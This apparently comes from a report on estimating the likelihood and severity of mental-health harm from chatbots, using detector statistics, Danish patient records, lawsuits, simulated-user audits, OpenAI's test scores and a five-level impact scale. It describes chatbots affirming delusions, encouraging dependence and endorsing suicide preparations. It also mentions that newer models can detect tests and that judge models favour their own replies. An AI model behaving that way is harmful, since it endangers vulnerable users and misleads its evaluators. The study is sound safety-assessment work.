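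Published figures can seem to contradict each other because they count different things. McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, contrast OpenAI's figure that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of an emergency with a finding by Common Sense Media, an American children's media group, that 72% of teenagers had used chatbots as "companions". They suggest that the two may not be competing measurements. The first counts messages, and the second counts people who have ever used a chatbot in a broad social way.

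### False positives

A company has to identify distressed users before it can count or help them. Suppose 1,500 of the hypothetical service's million weekly users show signs of suicidal planning. A detector with 90% sensitivity would correctly flag 90% of them, or 1,350 people, and miss the other 150. If the detector also had 99% specificity, it would correctly leave 99% of the remaining 998,500 users unflagged but wrongly flag 1%, or 9,985 people.

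Only 1,350 of the 11,335 people the detector flags, or 12%, are true cases. The detector is accurate by ordinary standards, but unaffected users outnumber affected ones so heavily that even a small error rate among them produces far more false positives than true cases. OpenAI makes the same point about its own system, comparing it to a test for a rare disease.

| Sign | Sensitivity | Specificity | People flagged | True cases among them | Cases missed |
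|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning (1,500 users) | 90% | 99% | 11,335 | 1,350 (12%) | 150 |
| Suicidal planning (1,500 users) | 99% | 99% | 11,470 | 1,485 (13%) | 15 |
| Suicidal planning (1,500 users) | 90% | 99.9% | 2,349 | 1,350 (57%) | 150 |
| Psychosis or mania (700 users) | 90% | 99% | 10,623 | 630 (6%) | 70 |

A more sensitive detector finds more of the people in danger, but the proportion of false alarms barely changes. Improving specificity removes most of the false alarms. Companies usually have to give up some of one to improve the other, since a detector that flags only the clearest statements will miss users who only hint that they are in danger.

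These rates are per person per week, so a detector that reads one message at a time needs a much lower error rate. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages and its errors are independent, a user who sends 50 harmless messages has a 39% chance of at least one false flag.

The same errors distort prevalence estimates. Suppose a detector flags exactly 0.15% of the service's users, or 1,500 people, and the company wants to know how many really show signs of suicidal planning. It can correct for the detector's errors with:

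True share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

With 90% sensitivity and no false positives, the answer is about 1,667 people. If sensitivity stays at 90% but the false-positive rate is 0.1%, it falls to about 556. With 50% sensitivity and no false positives, it rises to 3,000. OpenAI did not publish its system's precision (the share of flags that are correct) or recall (another name for sensitivity) alongside its estimates, so outsiders cannot tell whether its 0.15% is too high or too low, or by how much.

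The harm from a false flag depends on how the company responds. Anthropic's detector on Claude.ai also flags fiction about suicide, and the user then sees a banner with helpline details, which a novelist can ignore. If the invented service alerted a relative instead, it would wrongly alarm almost 10,000 families a week, and some users would never mention suicide again.

Human review could catch many of these mistakes, but it is slow. At five minutes per flag, reviewing 11,335 flags a week would take about 945 hours, the work of 24 full-time reviewers. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that a small team at OpenAI could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to find among millions.

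A sensitivity of 90% may also be optimistic for a real product. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents, and no alert arrived. The test can't be used to estimate sensitivity, because the conversations were staged and an alert may require more than detection, but it is a good reason to test the whole path from message to alert before relying on the alerts.

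### Patient records

Case reports start with people who are already ill or injured. Olsen and colleagues (2026) searched the health records of 53,974 patients who had contact with psychiatric services in the Central Denmark Region between September 2022 and June 2025. They looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 likely misspellings, and found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two of the researchers read the notes and agreed that the notes on 38 patients were compatible with harm from chatbot use. The main problem was delusions in 11 of these patients, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six, and an eating disorder in five. The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, for example to understand their symptoms or relieve loneliness.

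The series is useful because its cases come from notes that clinicians wrote during ordinary care, not from patients who came forward as victims of a chatbot. Delusions were still the most common problem, which gives some independent support to the concern about delusional feedback. The other evidence for that concern comes largely from people who sought out a support group or a survey. However, the clinicians may have read news stories about chatbots and delusions, and so been readier to record a delusion that involved ChatGPT.

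It's much harder to get a likelihood from the series. Dividing 38 by 53,974 gives 0.07%. This matches OpenAI's weekly estimate for psychosis or mania only by coincidence, since one figure covers Danish psychiatric patients over nearly three years and the other covers all ChatGPT users in a week. Dividing 38 by the 126 patients whose notes mention chatbots gives 30%, but staff were probably more likely to write about a chatbot if it seemed to be causing problems.

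The rate should be calculated among patients who used chatbots, but nobody recorded how many did. If a tenth of all patients used them, the rate would be 0.7%, and if half did, it would be 0.14%. Many cases may also have gone unrecorded, because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the study, calls the 38 cases "the tip of the iceberg". He also attributes part of the rise in such notes over time to greater awareness among staff. The count could also be too high, because some of the 38 patients might have become just as ill without a chatbot. Østergaard says that the study does not establish a direct causal link.

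Østergaard nevertheless urges caution about chatbot use by people with severe mental illness such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. That advice is reasonable, because a clinician can act on a plausible mechanism and a handful of worrying cases when the precaution has few downsides. A likelihood rating requires more evidence, and this study gives no figure for users with no psychiatric history.

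### Lawsuits and individual cases

Lawsuits can supply detail that medical records lack, and one well-documented case is enough to prove that a kind of failure can happen. PolitiFact reports that the parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had acted as his "suicide coach". Seven other parties sued the company that November over deaths and other mental health emergencies. A court has since combined several such cases into a single proceeding in California. If a case produces complete chat logs, they can show what the user wrote, how the chatbot replied and in what order. Company documents might show which safeguards were in place.

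Legal complaints are allegations written to win a case, and OpenAI argues that initial filings often leave out relevant circumstances. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but the point is fair, since other illness, drugs or a family crisis may matter as much as the chat. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a clinical case report, the doctors judged that the chatbot was one of several interacting factors and not the primary cause. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, concludes that such reports can suggest how a chatbot might worsen psychosis but cannot establish that it does.

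Lawsuits are even less suited than patient records to estimating a rate. Dividing those eight lawsuits by ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would give one in 100 million, but that figure is meaningless because a case reaches court only if someone discovers the conversations, blames the chatbot, finds a lawyer and accepts publicity. The 185 accounts that Morrin and colleagues studied can't give a rate either, because they come from an unknown number of users. Older cases may also overstate b today. In simulations by Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, newer models were far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide or reinforce delusions, according to Axios' *Study* (2026).

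Causation would be hard to establish even with a complete count of deaths. Suppose that 14 in 100,000 people like the service's users die by suicide each year, with or without the service. Among a million users, that is 140 deaths a year. Many of those people would have used the service in their last weeks, and some would have told it how they felt. Their families would find the conversations and might understandably blame the company, even if the chatbot had made no difference.

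Suppose the chatbot causes ten additional deaths, raising the expected total from 140 to 150. A yearly count that averages 140 typically varies by about 12 in either direction by chance alone, so the company could not see the ten deaths in its total. To detect them, researchers would have to follow large numbers of similar people with different levels of chatbot use, and allow for the possibility that people in distress seek out chatbots more.

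### "Only 0.15% are affected"

A manager at the invented service might argue that only 0.15% of users are affected, so the likelihood of harm is low. The argument has three premises:

1. In a given week, 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning or intent.
2. The users who show these signs are the ones the chatbot affects.
3. A share that small means that harm is unlikely.

The 0.15% is a reasonable starting figure, but it comes from ChatGPT and covers only explicit signs in one week. A companion service could have a higher rate, and the number of people over a year could be many times the weekly number. The manager should at least say "0.15% a week, if our users resemble ChatGPT's".

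The 0.15% figure counts users who show explicit signs of suicidal intent, which is a poor measure of how many are affected. A woman who tells a companion character that she is tired of being alive may not be counted, yet a bad reply could still hurt her. The figure also excludes users who say nothing about suicide but may be withdrawing from their friends or becoming convinced of a conspiracy.

The manager cannot infer a low likelihood from the small share, because the share is calculated over all users, including those who are not suicidal. To learn how dangerous the service is for suicidal users, the company needs b, which cannot be worked out from the 0.15%. The figure would be the same whether the chatbot answered every suicidal user well or answered one in five badly, but in the second case 300 people a week would be getting replies that might endanger them. Even a low likelihood would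 not settle whether the risk is acceptable, because the worst possible outcome is death.

Most of the 1,500 people a week were probably already distressed when they came to the chatbot, and some may have left better off, so counting them all as harmed by it would overstate the harm. OpenAI observes that mental health symptoms exist in every society, so any service with enough users will have some who are suicidal. In a survey reported in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and 91.7% of those found it at least somewhat helpful.

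Users' approval of a conversation is weak evidence that it benefited them. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave more thumbs-up ratings than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, judgements or actions. For example, a man whose chatbot agrees with his unfounded belief that his neighbours are spying on him may well rate the advice as very helpful.

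For now, the service can record only that around 1,500 users a week may show signs of suicidal planning, and that it does not know how many of them its replies injure. It cannot observe i or i₀ in its own data, but it can estimate b by having clinicians review a sample of real conversations or by testing how the chatbot responds to simulated users.

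## Likelihood from tests

Reviewing real conversations is the most direct way to measure b, the share of users in a risky exchange who receive a bad reply, but it can be done only after those replies have reached people. Tests with simulated users, either scripted or played by an AI, can estimate b before release. They also let a company compare how two versions of a model reply in the same situation.

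### How a simulated-user test works

The tester first chooses user profiles, each describing who the user is and what they want from the chatbot. For the example service, one profile might describe a depressed sixteen-year-old who wants a companion character to agree that she is a burden to her family.

The tester then either writes all the user's messages in advance or has another language model play the user. Messages written in advance give every chatbot the same test, but because they are fixed, the user gets worse even after an excellent reply. A language model can respond to what the chatbot writes, but no two runs are the same.

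Next, someone scores the replies against a written definition of a bad reply. Clinicians are slow and expensive, so large tests often use a language model as the judge. The tester then has to compare the judge's scores with clinicians' scores on a sample. High correlation is not enough, because a judge that rated every reply two points safer than clinicians did would correlate with them perfectly but undercount failures.

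The size of the test also limits what it can show. Suppose a chatbot gives no bad replies in 300 independent test conversations. If its true failure rate were 1%, it would still get this result about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the tester can rule out rates much above 1% but not rates below it. At 1%, about 15 of the 1,500 users who may show signs of suicidal planning each week would receive a bad reply. Repeating a test with the same user profile adds less information than writing a new profile, because it shows only how the chatbot responds to one imagined person.

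### An audit of 30 simulated users

Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, audited nine chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta. They created 30 simulated user profiles, each pairing one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment) with one of six intents. The intents were to get the chatbot to confirm a belief, approve a risky action, offer reassurance, become a close companion, play down symptoms or glorify an extreme state of mind. They ran each profile three times against each chatbot, producing 810 conversations.

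Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the user. It was told to stay in character and steer the chatbot towards an unsafe reply, without directly asking for steps to self-harm, violence or crime. Each conversation ended after ten exchanges, or earlier if Sonnet 4.5 judged that the chatbot had failed. Two Claude models then scored the chatbot from 1 to 10 on 13 dimensions of mental health risk, one rating single exchanges and the other whole conversations. The dimensions include enabling self-harm, playing along with delusions, encouraging dependence and a general measure of "concerning behavior".

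Chatbots gave the most concerning replies to simulated users with psychosis or mania, and the least concerning to those with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Requests to glorify an extreme state, form a close bond or help with a risky action led to worse replies than requests for reassurance. The chatbots scored as significantly safer when a psychologically healthy simulated user had the same six intents.

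Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score for concerning behaviour, 1.02, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02. Grok 4 had the highest. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except at xAI. Companies have since replaced most of these models, so the ranking is less useful now than the differences between kinds of user.

Concerning behaviour also increased as conversations went on, fastest in those involving mania and psychosis. To find out whether one bad reply leads to others, the researchers took 482 conversations, replaced the first reply that scored 7 or more with a safer one, and let both versions continue. The edited conversations stayed safer for the next five exchanges, but only by about 0.4 points on the ten-point scale. An early bad reply seems to make later ones worse, but in this test most of the danger remained after the researchers replaced that reply.

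To check the judge, the researchers had 27 doctors rate 375 single exchanges. A doctor's ratings correlated with the judge's at 0.49, compared with 0.41 between two doctors. By this measure the judge did as well as another doctor, but the doctors agreed only loosely among themselves. None of them said they were a psychiatrist, although 17 did not give a specialty. A psychiatrist among the researchers also scored a third of the whole conversations, and those scores matched the judge's more closely (0.73, where 1 is perfect consistency).

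The researchers adjusted for some doctors rating more harshly than others before they calculated these correlations. The check therefore shows that the judge ranks exchanges roughly as doctors do, but not that it uses the same threshold for calling an exchange unsafe, and any failure rate depends on that threshold.

The researchers also found that judge models rated their own replies as safer than other judges did. This could have helped Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out safest in an audit where it also played the user and scored the single exchanges. When GPT-5 replaced it in both roles, Claude's score rose to 1.9, still below the 3.02 that GPT-5 had received in the original audit.

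### Simulations built from real cases

Psychiatrists designed the profiles in that audit from clinical knowledge. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht et al., 2025) started instead from 18 reported cases in which a chatbot appeared to have contributed to serious harm, three each of addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. The addiction scenarios are mostly about dependence on a chatbot, so they are the closest to emotional over-attachment.

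GPT-5 summarised what the chatbot had done in each case and what had followed. It then wrote five variations for each of 24 combinations of age, gender and income, for a total of 2,160 scenarios. It also wrote the user's messages in advance, following clinical models of how each condition progresses. In one scenario, a young child begins by chatting about her puppy and ends up in tears, threatening to smash her tablet if the chatbot does not come back.

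The researchers sent these messages to four models: GPT-5, Google's Gemma 3, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Euryale, a modified Llama model popular for companionship and role-play. This produced 157,054 exchanges. A smaller OpenAI model, GPT-5-mini, then classified each reply after the opening messages by its effect on the user's situation. It classified 53% of replies as improving the situation, 37% as worsening it and 10% as making no difference.

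On average, GPT-5 improved the situation in 86.7% of replies and Euryale in 25.8%. In the suicide scenarios, GPT-5 improved the situation 91.9% of the time, while Euryale made it worse 58.7% of the time. A companion service built on a model like Euryale therefore could not rely on test results for ChatGPT.

Results also varied by type of harm. Among non-neutral replies, the four models together worsened the situation in 34.1% of those about suicide, 49.6% about psychosis and 54.7% about addiction. The researchers suggest that this is because developers have trained models more on explicit crises with established clinical protocols. The results by stage fit this explanation, as GPT-5 improved the situation in 76.4% of replies at the earliest stage of a condition but 93.0% at the fourth, when the signs were more obvious.

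The study's judge is weaker than the audit's. In one suicide scenario, a user sets the household bills to pay automatically and leaves important papers in a folder for a niece. Gemma's reply described this as practical and brave, and the judge classed the reply as harmful. The reply may well have been a failure, but the judge and Gemma had different information. The researchers gave the judge a description of the scenario that included its expected outcome, which Gemma did not have, and withheld the earlier conversation, which Gemma did have and which may have made the danger clear.

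Archiwaranguprok and colleagues left out the earlier conversation so that the judge would assess each reply independently. They did not check the judge's assessments against clinicians', and they acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. The large gaps between models are probably real, but the 37% depends too much on the scripts and the judge to use as an estimate of b.

### OpenAI's test scores

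OpenAI tests its own models on all three harms. In October 2025, it compared an updated version of GPT-5 with the August version and with the older GPT-4o.

| Subject | Compliant replies, August GPT-5 | Compliant replies, October GPT-5 | Fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o, rated by clinicians | Estimated fall in non-compliant replies in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 27% | 92% | 39% | 65% |
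| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 52% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 42% | about 80% |

"Compliant" means an automated grader found that the reply met OpenAI's written description of desired behaviour. The tests included more than 1,000 difficult conversations on each subject. For the comparison with GPT-4o, psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives almost identical scores for emotional reliance and for psychosis, mania and delusions, but describes them as the share of replies that OpenAI's policies do not forbid. The two documents probably report the same tests. If so, the standard is lower than "desired behaviour" suggests, because a reply can contain nothing OpenAI forbids and still be of little use to a frightened person. The addendum also splits self-harm into two tests. Scores rose from 87.4%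 to 93.3% for conversations about intent and from 80.5% to 89.0% for requests for instructions.

Some of the improvement may come from how OpenAI chose the test cases. It built the tests around conversations that its existing models had handled badly, so those models were bound to get low scores. Suppose a model fails at random on one prompt in ten, and a tester keeps only the prompts it failed. The model has scored 0% on that set, but it would score about 90% on a second run, with no change to the model. OpenAI did retrain its model, and the clinicians' ratings and the estimates from real use also point to an improvement, but the rise from 27% to 92% probably overstates it.

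Clinicians agreed with each other on whether a reply was desirable in 71–77% of cases. How good that is depends on how often they would agree by chance. If each clinician approved half the replies at random, two of them would agree 50% of the time. If each approved 80%, they would agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

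If two clinicians agree on 74% of replies, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.48 when they would agree on 50% by chance, but only 0.19 when they would agree on 68% by chance. OpenAI describes the agreement as fair. An automated grader can apply one definition consistently, but if clinicians disagree on about a quarter of replies, a score of 97% does not mean that nearly all clinicians would approve of nearly all replies.

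OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra did as well as or better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on every safety test. The tests include conversations about self-harm in which the user's intent usually isn't clear from any single message. Astra also improved in all six categories of a test for users under 18, including self-harm and emotional reliance. OpenAI warns against comparing scores from different system cards because its policies, graders and test sets change, so an assessor can't measure progress since October 2025 by comparing Astra's scores with the 91%, 92% and 97% in the table.

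### From hard prompts to ordinary use

A failure rate on hard prompts does not measure the probability of failure in ordinary use. In the audit by Weilnhammer and colleagues, the chatbots other than Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave at least one reply scoring 7 or more in at least 482 of 720 conversations (67%). The model playing the user was trying to make the chatbot fail, which most people in distress are not doing, so this rate cannot be applied to the service's 1,500 users a week to predict about 1,000 bad replies. Weilnhammer and colleagues call their results a "risk floor" because 30 profiles cannot cover every kind of user, but the term should not be read as a minimum failure rate.

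OpenAI's tests are hard in a different way. The *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) describes them as close to a worst case, typically very long conversations in which earlier turns already contain bad replies from past models. Results from such tests can conflict with results from real use. GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than its predecessor on the hard mental health test but slightly better in early measurements among real users, though OpenAI had low statistical confidence in the second result.

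Relative improvements on tests don't reliably carry over to real use either. On the test for psychosis, mania and delusions, the share of non-compliant replies fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%. OpenAI estimated a 65% reduction in real use.

Testers can correct for an unrepresentative mix of prompts by reweighting. They divide risky exchanges into kinds, measure the failure rate for each kind, and weight each rate by how common that kind is in real use:

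b = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …

Here f is the failure rate for one kind of exchange, and w is that kind's share of all real risky exchanges. In the invented example below, the test contains 100 conversations of each kind.

| Kind of risky exchange | Failures in the test | Share of risky exchanges in the general chat | Share with companion characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit statement, short conversation | 1 in 100 | 70% | 30% |
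| Indirect signs | 5 in 100 | 25% | 30% |
| Long conversation with earlier bad replies | 30 in 100 | 5% | 40% |
| **Overall failure rate** | **12%** | **3.5%** | **13.8%** |

The test's average of 12% is more than three times the rate for the general chat, but slightly below the rate for companion characters. Hard tests can therefore understate b for a service whose users often have the kind of conversation that goes wrong. These rates are also per exchange, so a user who had four risky exchanges in the general chat, each with an independent 3.5% chance of failure, would have about a 13% chance of getting at least one bad reply.

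Reweighting requires information that few companies have published:

- **Real shares.** The company has to know how common each kind of exchange is, and it would usually get this from a detector with errors of its own.
- **Typical examples.** The test conversations of each kind must resemble real ones of that kind. If the tester chose them because earlier models had failed them, f will be wrong and no weighting can correct it.
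- **Full coverage.** A kind of exchange that is missing from the test has no failure rate to weight.
- **The real product.** Weilnhammer and colleagues tested models through developer interfaces, and OpenAI runs its tests without the safeguards it adds around the model. Users of a companion service get a character with a personality, a memory and perhaps a filter, any of which could change the replies.

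Newer models can also detect tests, which is a further problem, although Weilnhammer and colleagues found no sign of this in the chatbots they audited. A company can avoid most of these problems by drawing a random sample of real risky exchanges for clinicians to score. However, if b is 1%, a sample of 1,000 would contain only about ten bad replies, which is enough to estimate b roughly but not to compare two versions of a model reliably.

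### Scoring whole conversations

Testers also have to decide how much of the conversation to score. Suppose a man tells a companion character over twelve messages that his neighbours are spying on him. In one test, the character questions this from the start and finally suggests that he talk to his doctor. In another, it agrees with him eleven times and then makes the same suggestion. A judge that scored only the last reply would give both conversations full marks.

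In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026) argue that tests should assess each dialogue as a whole. They compare current tests with medical training, where examiners assess a trainee doctor on an entire interview with an actor, not on the last sentence. A score for the whole conversation can show when the chatbot first confirmed a false belief, whether it corrected itself, and how early it offered help.

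One test, psychosis-bench, uses scenarios of 12 turns in four phases. The judge receives all the earlier replies and scores whether the chatbot brings the user back to reality, perpetuates the delusion or amplifies it, and whether it enables harm. The judge also counts the times the chatbot directs the user to help. Companies have begun to run longer tests too, including a 40-turn test at OpenAI in which an older model's safeguards weakened.

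Some evidence suggests that scoring replies separately loses little information. In the audit by Weilnhammer and colleagues, the average score of a conversation's individual exchanges correlated at 0.87 with the score for the whole conversation. But those conversations had at most ten exchanges, whereas Morrin and colleagues note that harmful spirals often run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks. Averaging also discards the order of the exchanges, so a chatbot that recovers from a bad start can score the same as one that gets worse.

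Long transcripts are harder to judge because a few important lines can be easy to miss among many harmless ones. Szoke, in *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring*, tested a judge based on GPT-5 on 100 whole conversations, most of them 15 to 60 turns long. Three clinicians wrote the conversations to include risky behaviour by the user, the chatbot or both. The judge's accuracy was above 90% in all eight categories of behaviour, but its sensitivity ranged from 55% to 100%. It was particularly good at detecting users' thoughts of self-harm, but in its worst category it missed nearly half the cases. Its accuracy in that category was still high because most conversations did not contain the behaviour.

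Even a perfect score for a whole conversation would describe only the text. Morrin and colleagues point out that two people can write similar messages in very different states of mind, and that the patients at highest risk sometimes say the least. They recommend also asking users how certain they feel after a conversation, whether they would consider evidence against their belief, and how they slept that night. Their answers would begin to measure i, the chance of injury after a bad reply, but researchers could not ethically expose vulnerable people to bad replies to test it.

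### Measuring risk without measuring harm

Researchers at Microsoft propose leaving injury out of the measurement. Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, argue that a company cannot observe psychological harm directly, because it depends on the person and builds up over time. A company can, however, count chatbot behaviours that might plausibly lead to harm. They built detectors for eight:

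- claiming to be conscious
- claiming human experiences, such as a childhood
- claiming to have a body
- claiming emotions
- reinforcing attachment, for example by asking the user to stay because the chatbot would be lonely
- presenting itself as better than human relationships or a substitute for them
- promising to agree with the user whatever the evidence
- encouraging the user to violate someone's privacy

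Most of these eight relate to over-attachment. The promise of agreement is also relevant to delusional feedback. None of the eight covers replies that encourage suicide or confirm a particular false belief, so a company would need other detectors for those.

The team generated 47,062 chatbot replies with prompts designed to provoke the behaviours, and had language models label them. In the best detector, a simple classifier that needs little computing power picks out suspicious replies, and a language model then checks only those. On replies that a single human annotator had labelled, the detector had a precision of 0.86 (the share of its flags that were correct) and a recall of 0.76 (the share of cases it found), averaged over the eight behaviours. Some behaviours had few examples.

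Precision would probably be lower in ordinary use, where the behaviours are rarer. The team estimated it at about 76% on real conversations with Replika, a companion chatbot, with wide uncertainty. Role-play caused particular difficulty. When a character narrates that it takes the user's hand, a language model may flag this as a claim to have a body, although the user may understand it as fiction. A service with companion characters would produce many such replies.

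The team also ran the detector on 6,237 replies from the group whose chat logs Moore and colleagues had studied. It flagged 14.9% of them, and the flags came in clusters. After a reply that reinforced attachment, the next reply was 7.3 times more likely than average to do the same. One such reply may lead to another, or some conversations may have been romantic throughout while others were not, which would produce clusters without any escalation.

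A single remark can be used to test whether this measures risk. Suppose a companion character tells a user, "I missed you today." The detector's definitions count "I miss you" as a claim of emotion. The remark is a pleasantry when said once to someone returning from holiday, but hearing it every evening might make a widow who talks to the character for three hours feel guilty about spending an evening with her sister.

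Counting distinguishes one remark from thirty in a month. With a recall of 0.76, the detector would find about 23 of the thirty if its misses were independent. In practice, it might find nearly all of them or none, because a detector that misses a phrase once will often miss it again. The detectors also performed worst on claims of emotion.

A second user hears the remark as often as the widow but is probably in no danger. He is a lorry driver who chats with the character for ten minutes over breakfast, finds the remark funny and spends his evenings with his family. The detector has measured how often each of them was exposed to the behaviour, but not how likely either is to be injured or how badly, which is what the medical-device standard means by risk.

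Akpinar and colleagues' method therefore measures a suspected risk factor. They are right that it does not measure harm, but it does not yet measure risk either. Counting cigarettes became a way to estimate the risk of lung cancer only after researchers had followed smokers and non-smokers to compare how many developed it. The team acknowledges that someone still has to link patterns of chatbot behaviour to what happens to users. Until then, the company has no basis for deciding whether ten or thirty such remarks a month are too many.

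The example also raises a privacy problem. Each evening's conversation could look harmless even to a judge that read all of it, so the company has to link an account's replies over weeks to see the repetition. Akpinar and colleagues designed their detectors to read only the chatbot's replies, and they warn against using the results to judge individual users. The company could follow that warning by using the counts only to change how the character behaves, but it would still have to keep a record of what the character said to the widow each night.

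## Rating impact

The same bad reply could upset one user for an evening and lead to another user's death, so assessors can't rank harms by counting injuries alone. They also have to rate impact, which has several dimensions.

Severity for one person is how much the injury damages that person's health, safety, relationships or ability to function. Duration is how long the injury lasts, and reversibility is whether the person can recover what they lost. Duration does not determine reversibility. A man might be psychotic for only ten days but lose a job he never gets back, while a widow might be lonely for a year and recover fully once she starts seeing her sister again. Assessors have to ask about an effect more than once to learn how long it lasts. *Schema therapy versus treatment as usual for outpatients with difficult-to-treat depression* describes a trial in which patients report negative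 effects at every measurement point so that researchers can separate lasting effects from passing ones.

An assessor who gives a harm a higher impact rating because it is common counts the people affected twice, since the expected number of injuries already includes them. It is safer to rate the injury to one person and write the number of people affected next to the rating. This also works when one event, such as the withdrawal of a popular companion character, injures many people at once.

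A chatbot can harm people who have never used it. If a companion character convinces a man that his neighbours are spying on him and he attacks one of them, the neighbour may be harmed more than the user. The assessor should rate the harm to the neighbour separately, on the same scale.

### A five-level scale

The scale below rates the injury to one person, assuming the chatbot contributed to it. An injury gets the highest level whose description it meets.

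| Level | Description | Reinforcement of suicidal ideation | Emotional over-attachment | Delusional feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Slight | Distress or disruption that passes within days | A user feels more hopeless for an evening | A user cancels an outing to keep talking to a character | A user worries about a false idea for two days, then drops it |
| 2. Moderate | Weeks of distress, or a clear loss in one part of life, that ends without professional care | Passing thoughts of being better off dead return for a few weeks | A user stops seeing friends for a month | A user neglects work for weeks to pursue an imaginary discovery |
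| 3. Serious | An injury that needs outpatient care or disrupts daily life for months | A user needs treatment for persistent suicidal thoughts | A student stops attending classes and fails the year | A user needs outpatient treatment for a delusion |
| 4. Severe | An injury that needs hospital admission, or a loss that may be permanent | A user enters hospital in a suicidal crisis | A user's marriage ends | A user enters hospital with psychosis or loses a job |
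| 5. Critical | Death, a life-threatening injury or permanent disability | A user dies by suicide or survives a life-threatening attempt | A user attempts suicide after losing access to a character | A user dies or kills someone because of a delusion |

Each type of harm can fall at any of the five levels, so an assessor who gave suicidal reinforcement a 5 and over-attachment a 2 would be rating the type of harm rather than the injury it caused. Many of the outcomes in the 185 accounts sent to the Human Line Project, such as hospital admission and job loss, would fall at level 4.

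The psychotherapy trial in *Japan Unified Protocol Clinical Trial for Depressive and Anxiety Disorders (JUNP study)* uses a medical grading system that puts life-threatening events at grade 4 and deaths at grade 5. The scale above puts both at level 5 because whether someone survives a suicide attempt often depends on circumstances unrelated to the chatbot. The company should still count deaths separately within that level.

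### Anchors from clinical instruments

Psychotherapy can also harm people, and one way its researchers record the severity is by the care a person needs. *Bouldering-Psychotherapy for treating depression in adolescents (BooSt)*, a trial protocol, calls an emotional crisis mild if the participant needs no outside care and suffers no lasting consequences, moderate if it needs outpatient care but is reversible within weeks, and severe if it requires hospital admission and has potentially irreversible consequences. Reviewers can usually agree on whether a hospital admitted someone, even though clinicians often disagree about whether a chatbot's reply was bad. But admission also depends on whether a bed was available and anyone noticed the crisis. The five-level scale therefore uses the care an injury needs, whether or not the person receives it, and includes losses a doctor may never hear about,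 such as a failed school year.

*Evaluating the UE‐ATR Checklist* (Houben, Backus and colleagues, 2025) describes a checklist that therapists use to look for 16 kinds of unwanted event. They rate each event from 1 to 5 for severity and, separately, from 1 to 5 for how likely it is that the treatment caused it. Separate ratings would also help in assessing harms from chatbots. If a man enters hospital with psychosis after several nights without sleep and a long conversation with an agreeable chatbot, the assessor can rate the harm as severe and record the chatbot as "possibly related", instead of lowering the severity because the cause is uncertain.

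The checklist doesn't make it any easier to determine the cause, though. Houben and colleagues gave 104 clinicians and psychology students the same description of a disappointing course of therapy, and 59 of them, chosen at random, also got the checklist. The two groups divided responsibility between the therapist, the patient and other causes in almost exactly the same way.

Other instruments ask the patient. *Negative Effects of Psychological Treatments* (Rozental, Kottorp et al., 2016) introduced the Negative Effects Questionnaire, which has 32 items on problems such as worse symptoms, dependency and hopelessness. For each one, patients report whether it happened, how badly it affected them on a scale from 0 to 4, and whether the treatment or something else probably caused it. Another questionnaire, described in *Negative Effects of a Multimodal Inpatient CBASP Program*, covers effects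 on family, friends and partners and includes the statement "I feel addicted to my therapist." A company could replace "therapist" with "chatbot", but would then have to check that the new version still worked.

Patients and observers can rate the same event differently. Rozental and colleagues give the example of a patient who dislikes the anxiety an exercise provokes, while the therapist expects and may even welcome it. With delusional feedback, the disagreement may be reversed, because a user can enjoy conversations that terrify his wife. The company should ask relatives as well as users where it can.

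*A Risk Taxonomy for Evaluating AI-Powered Psychotherapy Agents* (Steenstra and Bickmore, 2025) draws on interviews with ten psychologists and a malpractice lawyer, who described harm as a spectrum from "bruises" such as feeling judged, through "cuts" such as worse symptoms, to a higher risk of suicide. The taxonomy separates immediate danger from gradual deterioration, which it measures against the person's own starting point. A user whose hopelessness rises from 3 to 6 out of 10 over a month of chatting has deteriorated, but one who starts and ends the month at 8 has not. Steenstra and Bickmore suggest paying attention to changes of more than one point, but they have not yet established that threshold empirically. To use this measure, a chatbot company would also need to ask users how they felt before they started.

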